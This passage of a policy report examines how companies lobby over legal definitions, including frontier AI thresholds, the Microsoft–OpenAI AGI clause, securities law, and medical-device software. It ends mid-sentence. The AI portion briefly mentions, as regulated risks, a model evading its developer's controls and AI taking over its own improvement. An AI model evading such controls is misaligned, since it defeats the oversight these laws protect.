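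California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, shows how lobbying can change which companies a law covers. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. A company with $300 million in revenue benefited from the higher threshold, while the largest companies benefited only from the other changes. The committee's list does not identify the opponents, who could have been a trade association, a mid-sized developer or one of the largest companies.

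Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. It had already asked for something similar in its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would exempt start-ups and very small companies based on either annual revenue or total spending on research and development.

The federal version began with a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have covered only developers that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have counted as "large".

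Critics objected that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could train a model of any size without any obligation to the government. The obvious example was Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Investors had valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product on the market.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill seven weeks later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold but sorts developers into three tiers, using totals from the past 36 months:

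- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. It has no minimum revenue.
- A **large frontier developer** has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large frontier developer** has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains what each tier would have to do. All frontier developers would report on new models and on serious safety incidents. Large ones would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it. Very large ones would need a licensed outside organisation to judge every six months whether their safety practices are good enough. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model from a developer in any tier.

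The change closed most of the gap, but King points out that a company could still spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and avoid the top tier, because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending. He would replace "and" with "or", so that either would be enough.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company would need to meet only one of the two financial thresholds.

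| Company | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion annual revenue, $30 billion spent over three years | large | very large | covered |
| Rich laboratory with no sales: 2 × 10²⁶, $12 billion spent over three years | exempt | basic reports only | covered |
| Small seller: 2 × 10²⁶, $60 million annual revenue, $300 million spent over three years | covered, not large | basic reports only | exempt |
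| Efficient seller: 3 × 10²⁵, $600 million annual AI revenue, $900 million spent over three years | exempt | exempt | covered |

An incumbent worried about a rich laboratory with no sales would prefer Anthropic's wording to either congressional text. Anthropic asked for a spending test, and one appeared in the bill the following month. But Congress used a lower revenue figure, a higher compute threshold, and "and" where Anthropic had used "or". Scott Peters, a co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, credited the improvements to researchers, experts and civil society advocates. The lack of a spending test was also easy to notice without Anthropic's help. There is also a good reason for the test that has nothing to do with competition, since a model can be just as dangerous when its maker has no customers.

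The rule for updating the thresholds is harder to defend. The FRONTIER Act would let an official at the Department of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, so the official could not bring a company back under the Act if more efficient training had taken it below the compute threshold. King proposes letting the official move the compute threshold in either direction and adding a test of dangerous capabilities.

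None of this would help Alder against Birch. To count as a frontier model, a system must be trained on broad data, be designed for general output, be adaptable to many tasks, and exceed the compute threshold. Human approval appears only in the separate definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks and some crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Adding an approve button might help a company argue that its model poses less of this risk, but it wouldn't exempt the company from the law.

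The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July, its referral to two House committees, and no further action by early September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems. But sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that a separate Senate bill, still being written, was the only one with a chance before 2027.

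### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for stricter rules in two essays that autumn. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI development together, and the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

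In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. They call for risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators who work inside each company, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. They also call for a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. This limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

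The proposals are for frontier companies, which would certainly include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's June thresholds give the clearest idea of how large a frontier company would be.

David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, sees the proposals as an attempt to weaken competitors. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* recounts that he had earlier accused Anthropic of a "capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He had also accused the company of damaging start-ups by encouraging state regulation. Axios reported in December that he also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

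Sacks made a more specific charge in October, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That might well be true of a compute threshold alone, since the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year. But under Anthropic's June thresholds, a start-up would also need $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending to be covered.

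According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in his defence that he tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed to the exemptions for small companies and less capable models in many of the rules Anthropic has supported. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the company's threshold, but WIRED wrote that a few promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

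Both sides have a point. The floor protects nearly every start-up, but not the few with enough money to challenge Anthropic directly. Fixed compliance costs would burden such a challenger more than Anthropic, though they would probably be small compared with the cost of training the models. Exempting the challenger could also leave a dangerous model unexamined.

### Open weights, distillation and antitrust

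The argument over open-weight models comes closer to a dispute about a rival's design. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the leading American models and cost less. Quartz (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir then backed an open letter supporting open weights. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not. Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its business.

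Amodei denied it. He conceded banning open-weight models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim, and he proposed three other policies. One was a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on large amounts of another model's output. Forkast reports that the US government was investigating allegations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, and infers that Amodei was asking the state to protect his company's intellectual property in the name of safety.

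Amodei's request for action on distillation is documented, but his motive is Forkast's inference. A rule on distillation would certainly hurt companies that learn from Anthropic's models more than Anthropic itself. But it would restrict one way of obtaining training data, and Moonshot could still sell an open-weight model trained by other means. There is also a safety argument for the rule, since a copied model may gain the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A proposal to stop only large-scale copying of dangerous abilities would be better evidence of a safety motive than one that covered every use of a competitor's output.

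Testing rules can also burden publishers of open weights without mentioning them. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) notes that Anthropic wants companies to protect model weights and submit to outside testing above a threshold. It argues that a large closed laboratory can absorb the cost but most publishers of open weights can't. Amodei's June essay did not address this effect.

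A legal duty to "secure model weights" would forbid publishing them if a court read it literally. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring large developers to secure "nonpublic" weights. It lists releasing weights as an example of a change that may need a new risk assessment, which seems fair because nobody can recall a model after publication. An incumbent that wanted to exclude open models could try to get the word "nonpublic" deleted, but Anthropic's published proposals don't include that change.

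Critics of concentrated corporate power object to letting the leading companies design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make competitors adopt practices it already has, though he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants the agency to use its existing powers more aggressively. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

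Competitors that agree to release products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the laboratories asked for. Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and slow down without anyone else's permission. But if Anthropic slowed down alone, it could lose customers to a less careful company, so a sincere company would want a common rule as much as a cynical company would.

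Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a practice and uses it to recruit staff, and competitors then copy it. The company has already started working with embedded evaluators. This early start fits Karpf's suspicion equally well, since a company that adopts a practice first has already paid for it when a law requires it of everyone else. Karpf's doubts about the evaluators' independence are more persuasive. He writes that if they earn a fifth of what their colleagues at Anthropic do, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

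The speed limit could change which company leads, depending on how a statute defined a "much stronger" model. Suppose one company is 60 days ahead of another and the waiting period is 75 days. If both must wait, the leader stays 60 days ahead. If the rule applies only to a model stronger than anything on the market, the leader must wait but the follower, arriving later with an equal model, does not, so the follower would begin using its model for research 15 days before the leader. The leader should therefore want the rule to compare each model with its maker's previous one, while the follower should want a comparison with the market.

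So far, the accusation of regulatory capture mostly concerns costs, timing and influence. The distillation proposal would restrict a method that some rivals use, and strict testing would burden open-weight models more. But neither essay proposes a definition that would permit Anthropic's type of product while banning another company's equivalent.

### The bill that leaked

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained through a leak in October 2026, is much better evidence of what the company wanted in a statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or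 a model that evaded its developer's controls.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The draft would also override some state laws and prevent the department from setting safety standards later. Hashim said it did have good provisions on security and automated AI research.

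He says Anthropic made the request because it wanted protection from the government after its conflicts with the Trump administration. That motive is self-interested, but these provisions would also have protected OpenAI and Google. Under the test, the request is unusually well documented, but the provisions critics attacked don't burden rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and Congress hasn't adopted the draft.

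Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's public framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few of them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. Hashim reports that after the criticism, Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

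The public framework from June and the private draft from the autumn had the same general aims, but only the draft included the court procedure and the rules for evaluators that critics attacked. Anyone who judged Anthropic's lobbying by its essays alone would have missed these provisions. OpenAI's public position left similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint gave far more detail on overriding state law than on thresholds or measurement methods.

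Leaks and freedom of information requests produce a biased sample of lobbying. They over-represent embarrassing documents and miss conversations, as well as suggestions that a legislative aide retypes as their own. OpenAI's 2022 paper became public because EU law gives people access to many official documents, while the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. A written request can show what a company wanted on a particular date, but not what the company said privately about a competitor or whether legislators would have chosen the same words without the request.

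### The definition of AGI in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a commercial interest in the definition of AGI for years because their contract depended on it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and gained rights to its technology, but only to technology developed before AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built one. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest models by deciding that they qualified as AGI.

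The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to calculate than general ability, but it measures earning power instead. A system that cured several diseases would fail the test if it earned nothing, and a profitable advertising system might pass. The test also suited Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn that much.

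In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made the declaration less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, compute limits would apply to its models. In this case a definition of AGI helped decide what a competitor could build, though the competitor had agreed to it.

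In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal again, so that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Over several years, the companies had gone from relying on a board's judgment to relying on a profit figure, then a panel, and finally a fixed date for the payments.

Legislators can't copy that last step, because a date doesn't distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one. They could copy the panel, but its members would face pressure from companies that had never agreed to accept their decision. Microsoft could bargain for better terms each time the definition threatened its business. If a statute's definition covered Birch's product, Birch would have to persuade Parliament to amend it while the product was off the market.

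## Case history: what counts as a security

In American law, shares, bonds and many other investments are securities, and this label determines how a company may sell them. A company must usually register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering them to the public, and publish a prospectus describing its finances and the risks. People who sell securities need licences, and marketplaces where securities are traded must also register. A product without the label avoids most of these requirements, so companies have argued over the definition for decades. The dispute over indexed annuities, a savings product, is over, so we can see who won, but disputes over crypto-assets continue.

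### The Howey test

The Securities Act of 1933 lists familiar products such as stocks and bonds, then adds "investment contract" without defining it. The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). An arrangement is an investment contract if it has four elements:

1. People invest money
2. in a common enterprise
3. and expect profits
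4. that come from the efforts of others.

The opinion required profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts relaxed that requirement, so an investment can still be a security if the investor does a little of the work.

The Howey Company sold small strips of a Florida citrus grove, and a sister company offered to tend the trees. On paper, buyers got land and a gardening contract. The Court looked at how the business worked:

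- **Money:** buyers paid a set price per acre.
- **Common enterprise:** the companies pooled the fruit and gave each owner a share of the net profits. Most buyers owned less than five acres, too little to farm economically.
- **Expected profits:** the sellers told buyers that the 1943–44 season had returned 20%.
- **Efforts of others:** the service contract usually lasted ten years and gave the company full possession of the land. Most buyers lived outside Florida and knew nothing about growing citrus.

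All four elements were present, so the company had been selling unregistered securities. Someone who bought ten acres and grew the oranges themselves would not have been buying a security.

Buyers didn't have to sign the service contract, and Justice Frankfurter pointed out in his dissent that nine of the 51 buyers in the period had not. The majority answered that offering the whole package was enough. Under a similar test for AI, an approve button that customers can switch off might not help Alder much.

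The Court called its definition "a flexible rather than a static principle", because people who want other people's money keep inventing new schemes.

### Indexed annuities: the insurers win

The Securities Act exempts annuities, contracts in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and pays them back later, often as a regular income. State insurance departments supervise them instead. With an indexed annuity, the interest depends on a stock-market index. Suppose a retired teacher puts $100,000 into one that pays at most 6% a year. If the index rises 12%, she earns $6,000. If it falls 20%, she earns nothing but keeps her $100,000, provided she doesn't withdraw it early.

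Since 1986 the SEC had offered a safe harbour for certain annuities. In December 2008 it issued Rule 151A, which would classify indexed annuities as securities from 12 January 2011, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Ordered to Reconsider Annuity Rule* (2009). The rule covered an indexed annuity if the insurer was more likely than not to pay more than the guaranteed amount. The teacher's annuity would almost certainly have been a security, because stock indexes rise in most years.

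American Equity and other insurers sued, telling the court that the rule would cost up to $2 billion and threaten the survival of companies that sold these annuities (James 2009, *SEC FIA Rule Threatens Firms*). Insurance agents without a securities licence sold many of their products. The association of state insurance commissioners, whose members had supervisory powers to protect, also sued.

The insurers lost the argument about what an annuity is because the D.C. Circuit considered the SEC's reading of an ambiguous law reasonable (Hamilton, 2010). But the law also required the SEC to consider how the rule would affect efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the court found the SEC's analysis arbitrary. In 2009 the court told the SEC to reconsider. After an insurer asked for a rehearing, the court threw out the rule in *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities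 and Exchange Commission* (2010).

By then the insurers had a second way to defeat Rule 151A, through Congress. *D.C. Court Vacates SEC Rule on Annuities Ahead of Senate Reform Vote* (Carr, 2010) reported that members of Congress had added an amendment to reverse the rule in the financial reform bill that became the Dodd–Frank Act. They added it in the conference committee, where House and Senate negotiators merge their versions of a bill. The SEC could have repaired its economic analysis and tried again, but it couldn't overrule Congress.

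The amendment became section 989J of the Act. It keeps an indexed annuity outside securities law if the contract meets state rules on minimum payouts and its value doesn't vary with a separate account, which is a pool of investments whose losses fall on the customer. The state or the insurer must also have adopted model rules requiring sellers to check that the product suits the buyer.

Insurers avoided the cost of registration, agents kept selling without a securities licence, and the state commissioners kept their powers. The SEC lost, as did companies selling mutual funds and variable annuities, which compete for the same savings and still had to register. Buyers got a suitability check instead of a federal prospectus, and it is hard to say whether that left them better off. Registration might have raised prices, but many people find the caps and withdrawal charges on indexed annuities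 difficult to understand.

On the three-question test, the insurers clearly asked to stay outside securities law, and Congress granted the request. The second answer is less clear, because the law raised no one's costs but preserved a difference in costs that Rule 151A would have removed. Section 989J is closer to the relief OpenAI sought in Europe than to Alder's clause.

The insurers also had a reasonable argument about consumer protection. The teacher can't lose her savings to a fall in the stock market, one of the main risks described in a prospectus. State regulators check that insurers can pay, and section 989J gave states a reason to adopt stricter sales rules.

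### Crypto-assets: securities or commodities?

A crypto-asset is a token recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. If a company sells tokens to pay for a network it promises to build, the sale looks a lot like the sale of Howey's grove. Bitcoin has no such company behind it, so regulators treat it as a commodity, like gold. Many other tokens fall between these two cases.

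The same token can count as a security in one sale and not in another. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that the company Ripple had sold securities when it sold its XRP tokens to institutions under written contracts, but not when it sold XRP anonymously on exchanges, because buyers there couldn't know whether their money was going to Ripple or to another seller. The case lasted nearly five years and ended with a $125 million penalty. Ripple could afford that, but few start-ups could have paid the legal fees alone.

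The CLARITY Act, a bill to divide the crypto market between two regulators, would rely less on Howey. In the version the House passed in July 2025, a token is a "digital commodity" if its value comes from the use of its blockchain. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) would oversee trading in these tokens. The SEC would still regulate digital versions of shares and bonds, as well as companies that sell tokens to raise money. Issuers would have fewer duties once a network was "mature", which roughly means that no person or group controls it.

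Crypto companies had wanted such a law for years. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of the crypto exchange Coinbase, complained that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). But the bill would give most control to the CFTC, which is far smaller than the SEC. Critics see this as a way for the industry to avoid close scrutiny, but industry executives deny that.

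Most of what the industry asked for would lower its own costs rather than raise a competitor's. But a Senate draft from January 2026 contained a clause that favoured established tokens. It would have treated a token as a non-security if, by 1 January 2026, the token was the main asset of a fund listed on an American exchange. Bitcoin, XRP and several others qualified, but tokens launched after that date never could. One argument for the clause is that the qualifying tokens already had large markets and public trading records. It's unclear who asked for the cut-off date, which leaves the first question of the test unanswered.

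A motion to begin debate on the CLARITY Act failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes in favour and 50 against when it needed 60 to pass, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). Democrats objected, among other things, that companies could escape securities law by presenting share-like interests as tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican supporter, replied that the bill already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security", according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). Both sides therefore wanted the law to judge these tokens by their economic substance, but they disagreed about whether the bill's text did so.

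The bill had not become law by early December. It will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Daodu considered passage unlikely. Democrats, who take control of both chambers that month, have discussed writing a broader version.

### Citadel Securities and the word "exchange"

Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the small gap between the two prices. It handles a large share of American retail investors' stock orders. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, includes software that can do a similar job on a blockchain. An "automated market maker" holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by formula. A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

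x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokenised shares (digital tokens that represent ordinary shares) and $100,000, so k, the product of the two, is 100 million. If a buyer takes ten shares, 990 remain, and the pool must hold $100,000,000 / 990, or about $101,010, to keep k the same. The buyer therefore pays about $1,010, or $101 a share, and no trading desk has to quote a price. Anyone can put assets into the pool and earn fees.

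The Securities Exchange Act requires exchanges, brokers and dealers to register. DL News reported that in July 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the decentralised exchange Uniswap, argued that DeFi software for trading tokenised shares should be exempt. The same month, Citadel Securities urged the SEC to resist "self-serving requests for broad exemptions", quoted in Markets Media's *Citadel Securities Comments to SEC on Tokenized Equities* (2025).

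Citadel Securities made its main submission in December, in a 13-page letter titled *Tokenized U.S. Equity Securities & DeFi Trading Protocols* (2025). It asked the SEC to "refrain from granting broad exemptive relief" from the definitions of an exchange and a broker-dealer. By law, an exchange is any group that provides a marketplace for bringing together buyers and sellers of securities. Citadel argued that many DeFi systems qualify because people write and update the code, the code matches trades by fixed rules, and users accept those rules when they place an order. It also listed eleven kinds of business that might count as brokers or dealers, including wallet providers, software developers and the validators who confirm transactions on a blockchain.

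This is one of the closest parallels in securities law to Alder and Birch. Citadel had already registered and built its business around the rules. An automated pool has no compliance department, and a validator may not know which customer placed an order, so a duty to register would effectively ban some of these businesses. But Citadel was asking the SEC to apply an old definition to everyone, which is easier to defend than asking for a new one that fits only its own product. Citadel also supported using blockchains to settle trades and record who owns a share.

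a16z (2025), as Andreessen Horowitz calls itself, replied that Citadel wanted to extend registration to almost anyone with even a "tangential connection" to a DeFi transaction. The Blockchain Association, a trade group, accused Citadel of ignoring the difference between intermediaries and the infrastructure they use. They have a point about the length of Citadel's list. A company that earns a fee by choosing where to send a customer's order acts much like a broker, but someone who only wrote the code does not.

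The investor-protection case for Citadel's wording is still strong. Registered exchanges must report trades, watch for manipulation and halt trading during major company news. Brokers may not trade ahead of their customers, whereas on a blockchain someone who sees a pending order can sometimes pay to get in front of it. Citadel also cited data showing that more than 40% of failed digital-asset trading platforms since 2014 left users with nothing. That figure covers trading platforms generally, so it is weaker evidence about automated pools, which often work without a company holding customers' money.

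The SEC rejected most of the request. On 17 September 2026, two days after the Senate vote, it exempted some venues for tokenised shares from the definition of an exchange, and some of the firms that supply their pools from the definition of a dealer. Under the conditions described in Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026), venues must report trades, limit their volume, and stop trading a stock when its main exchange halts it, and they may not lend to traders. These conditions address several of Citadel's complaints, though Citadel had said that such limits would not be enough.

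On the three-question test, the answers for Citadel's letter are therefore fairly clearly yes on the request and the burden on rivals, but mostly no on adoption.

The order also gives five years of relief to some DeFi companies but not others. A venue qualifies only if it admits verified or credentialed users, as WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) notes. Software that anyone can use anonymously does not qualify, though it may run on much the same code. The condition makes sense as protection against money laundering and fraud, but it gives companies that already check identities an advantage they may later want to defend.

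SIFMA, the main trade association for American brokers and investment banks, had asked for similar rules for businesses that do similar jobs, and it has kept pressing for changes. In *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026), SIFMA complained that the order took effect before anyone could comment on it. It also wanted the SEC to require a company's consent before a venue could trade tokens of its shares. Consent would protect companies from confusion over votes and dividends, but a new venue would have to get it from each company separately. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has since said that staff should begin writing formal rules in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026).

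### When is a reward interest?

A stablecoin is a token designed to stay worth one dollar. The issuer backs it with reserves such as short-term government debt, which earn interest. If the issuer passed this interest on to customers, the stablecoin would resemble a bank deposit or a money market fund, which is a security.

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, keeps regulated payment stablecoins outside the definition of a security. In return, issuers may not pay "any form of interest or yield" just because someone holds or uses the coin. Banks supported this ban, but it names only issuers, and exchanges can also pay customers. Coinbase receives part of the income from the reserves behind USDC, a stablecoin issued by another company, Circle, and has paid "rewards" to customers who hold it. At a rate of 4%, a customer with $10,000 in USDC would get $400 a year and probably wouldn't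 care which company paid it.

In August 2025 the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and other bank groups asked Congress to extend the ban to exchanges and issuers' affiliates. They warned that up to $6.6 trillion could leave bank deposits. That is an extreme upper bound, since customers would have to move practically all the money in their everyday accounts.

The Senate draft of January 2026 gave the banks part of what they wanted. It barred exchanges from paying interest "solely in connection with the holding" of a stablecoin, but allowed rewards for activities such as making payments. Coinbase withdrew its support for the bill, and the committee postponed its vote. Yet the word "solely" might have made the ban easy for Coinbase to avoid. An exchange could require one small purchase a month and still pay 4% on the whole balance. To stop this, the banks needed wording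 that also covered payments equivalent to interest, whatever the exchange called them.

Crypto's involvement with banking was still a central dispute just before the Senate's September vote on the Clarity Act, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026). The bill failed, so the GENIUS Act's ban on stablecoin issuers paying interest stayed in place but was not extended to exchanges.

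The banks' request is well documented. The extension would burden exchanges far more than banks, because banks can pay interest on deposits. For example, a bank could advertise 4% on a dollar balance, but an exchange could not. Congress has adopted the first half of the banks' request but not the second.

Banks argue that customers need protection because the federal government insures deposits up to $250,000 but doesn't insure stablecoins. A customer who sees "4% rewards" beside a dollar balance may assume that stablecoins are as safe as deposits. Banks also use deposits to make loans, and a small town might have trouble replacing a local bank that lost its deposits. But the GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe reserves for every coin, and many checking accounts pay almost no interest.

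A prominent warning that the balance is uninsured would address customers' confusion but not the loss of deposits. If the banks refused to accept the warning in place of a ban, that would suggest they cared more about deposits than about confused customers. Their concern could still be legitimate, because a run of withdrawals can hurt borrowers as well as shareholders.

### What happens under a flexible standard

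The Howey test is 80 years old, and no company has found a label that reliably avoids it. Under an AI law built the same way, courts would look at who directs a system in practice. The approve button would help Alder only if the clerk really made the decisions. Birch could argue that its spending limits and reports give people more real control.

Companies facing a flexible test can also ask for an exemption. The annuity insurers lost their argument about the meaning of the law but won their challenge to the SEC's economic analysis, then got a permanent exemption from Congress. The SEC can also grant exemptions itself. Randall (2026) describes in *Atkins* an August proposal that would add two exemptions for crypto issuers and a safe harbour from classification as a security. Better Markets' *Tokenization Is Not Crypto* (2026) warns that with enough exemptions it may not matter whether a tokenised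 share is a security. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial rules, but its point is sound. If an AI ban let an agency exempt products, a company might find it cheaper to seek an exemption than to fight over the definition.

A flexible test also gives more discretion to whoever runs the agency. The SEC pursued crypto companies aggressively under President Biden and reversed course under President Trump, though the statutes were much the same. Five-year limits like the one in the September order at least force officials to reconsider an exemption. Legislators could also require a public comment period before an exemption takes effect, though that would delay useful products.

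The main difference between securities law and a ban on general AI is that a company can still sell a security if it pays to comply with the rules. If Rule 151A had survived, insurers could have kept selling their annuities by registering them, printing prospectuses and using licensed sellers. They also had two years before the rule was due to take effect, and could keep selling while they sued. Under a ban, Birch could not register its product and keep selling it, and might have no revenue while it argued its case.

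A flexible standard is harder to use in a ban. The Supreme Court refused to excuse Howey for an honest mistake about the law, but the SEC sought only an order to stop the company's unregistered sales. A company facing criminal penalties like those in the Sanders–Casar bill would want to know in advance exactly what is illegal. Legislators would therefore have good reason to write a precise definition, and Alder would have wording ready to propose.

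## Case history: what counts as a medical device

In American law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence from companies that sell devices, inspect their factories and, for the riskiest products, require clinical trials before they are sold. Makers of clinical software and laboratory tests have spent decades arguing that their products fall outside the definition, or that a competitor's should fall inside it. Hearing-aid makers argued over a related distinction, between devices that shops can sell freely and those that require a professional.

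### Intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant, test reagent or "similar or related article" intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body are generally drugs instead.

The FDA infers a product's intended use from its labels, advertisements, sales talk and design. A small amplifier worn in the ear is a device if the seller offers it to people with hearing loss, but not if the seller offers it to birdwatchers with normal hearing. In its current guidance on clinical software, the FDA (2026) similarly says that software that analyses a person's retina to let them into a building is not a device. Software that looked for eye disease in the same image would be.

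This gives a seller considerable but not complete control over its own legal status. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that a reference to a disease, or a function that suggests clinical decision-making, can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight. The modest description also loses customers, because the birdwatchers' supplier can't advertise to the people who need the amplifier most.

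The maker of a general AI system would lose much less by describing it narrowly than the maker of a medical device would. If the company called its system a writing aid, customers would soon discover that it could also do their accounts.

### IBM asks Congress for an exclusion

After its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM began selling Watson to hospitals as an adviser on treatment, particularly for cancer. IBM argued that Watson was not a medical device and so did not need clinical trials to show that it was safe and effective, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM lobbies Congress to ease FDA regulations on Watson*. A draft House bill by Representative Fred Upton would have classed tools like Watson as "health software" and left them unregulated, according to Fierce Biotech's *How should IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson be regulated?*

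IBM's spending on this is hard to determine. Fierce Biotech attributes $5 million of lobbying in one year to the campaign for Watson. Fierce Healthcare puts all IBM's lobbying from 2013 to June 2017 at $26.4 million, and IBM says only a fraction of it concerned health software. Other companies wanted the same thing, including Athenahealth, which sells medical-records software and joined IBM in supporting a 2014 Senate bill with a similar aim. Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reports that industry lobbyists were "delighted" when the final text of the Cures bill appeared in late 2016, after more than three years of effort.

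That text became part of the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016. It removes several kinds of software from the device definition. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) points out that some of these were arguably never devices, so part of what the companies won was legal certainty.

Software that advises on the care of patients, known as clinical decision support, escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

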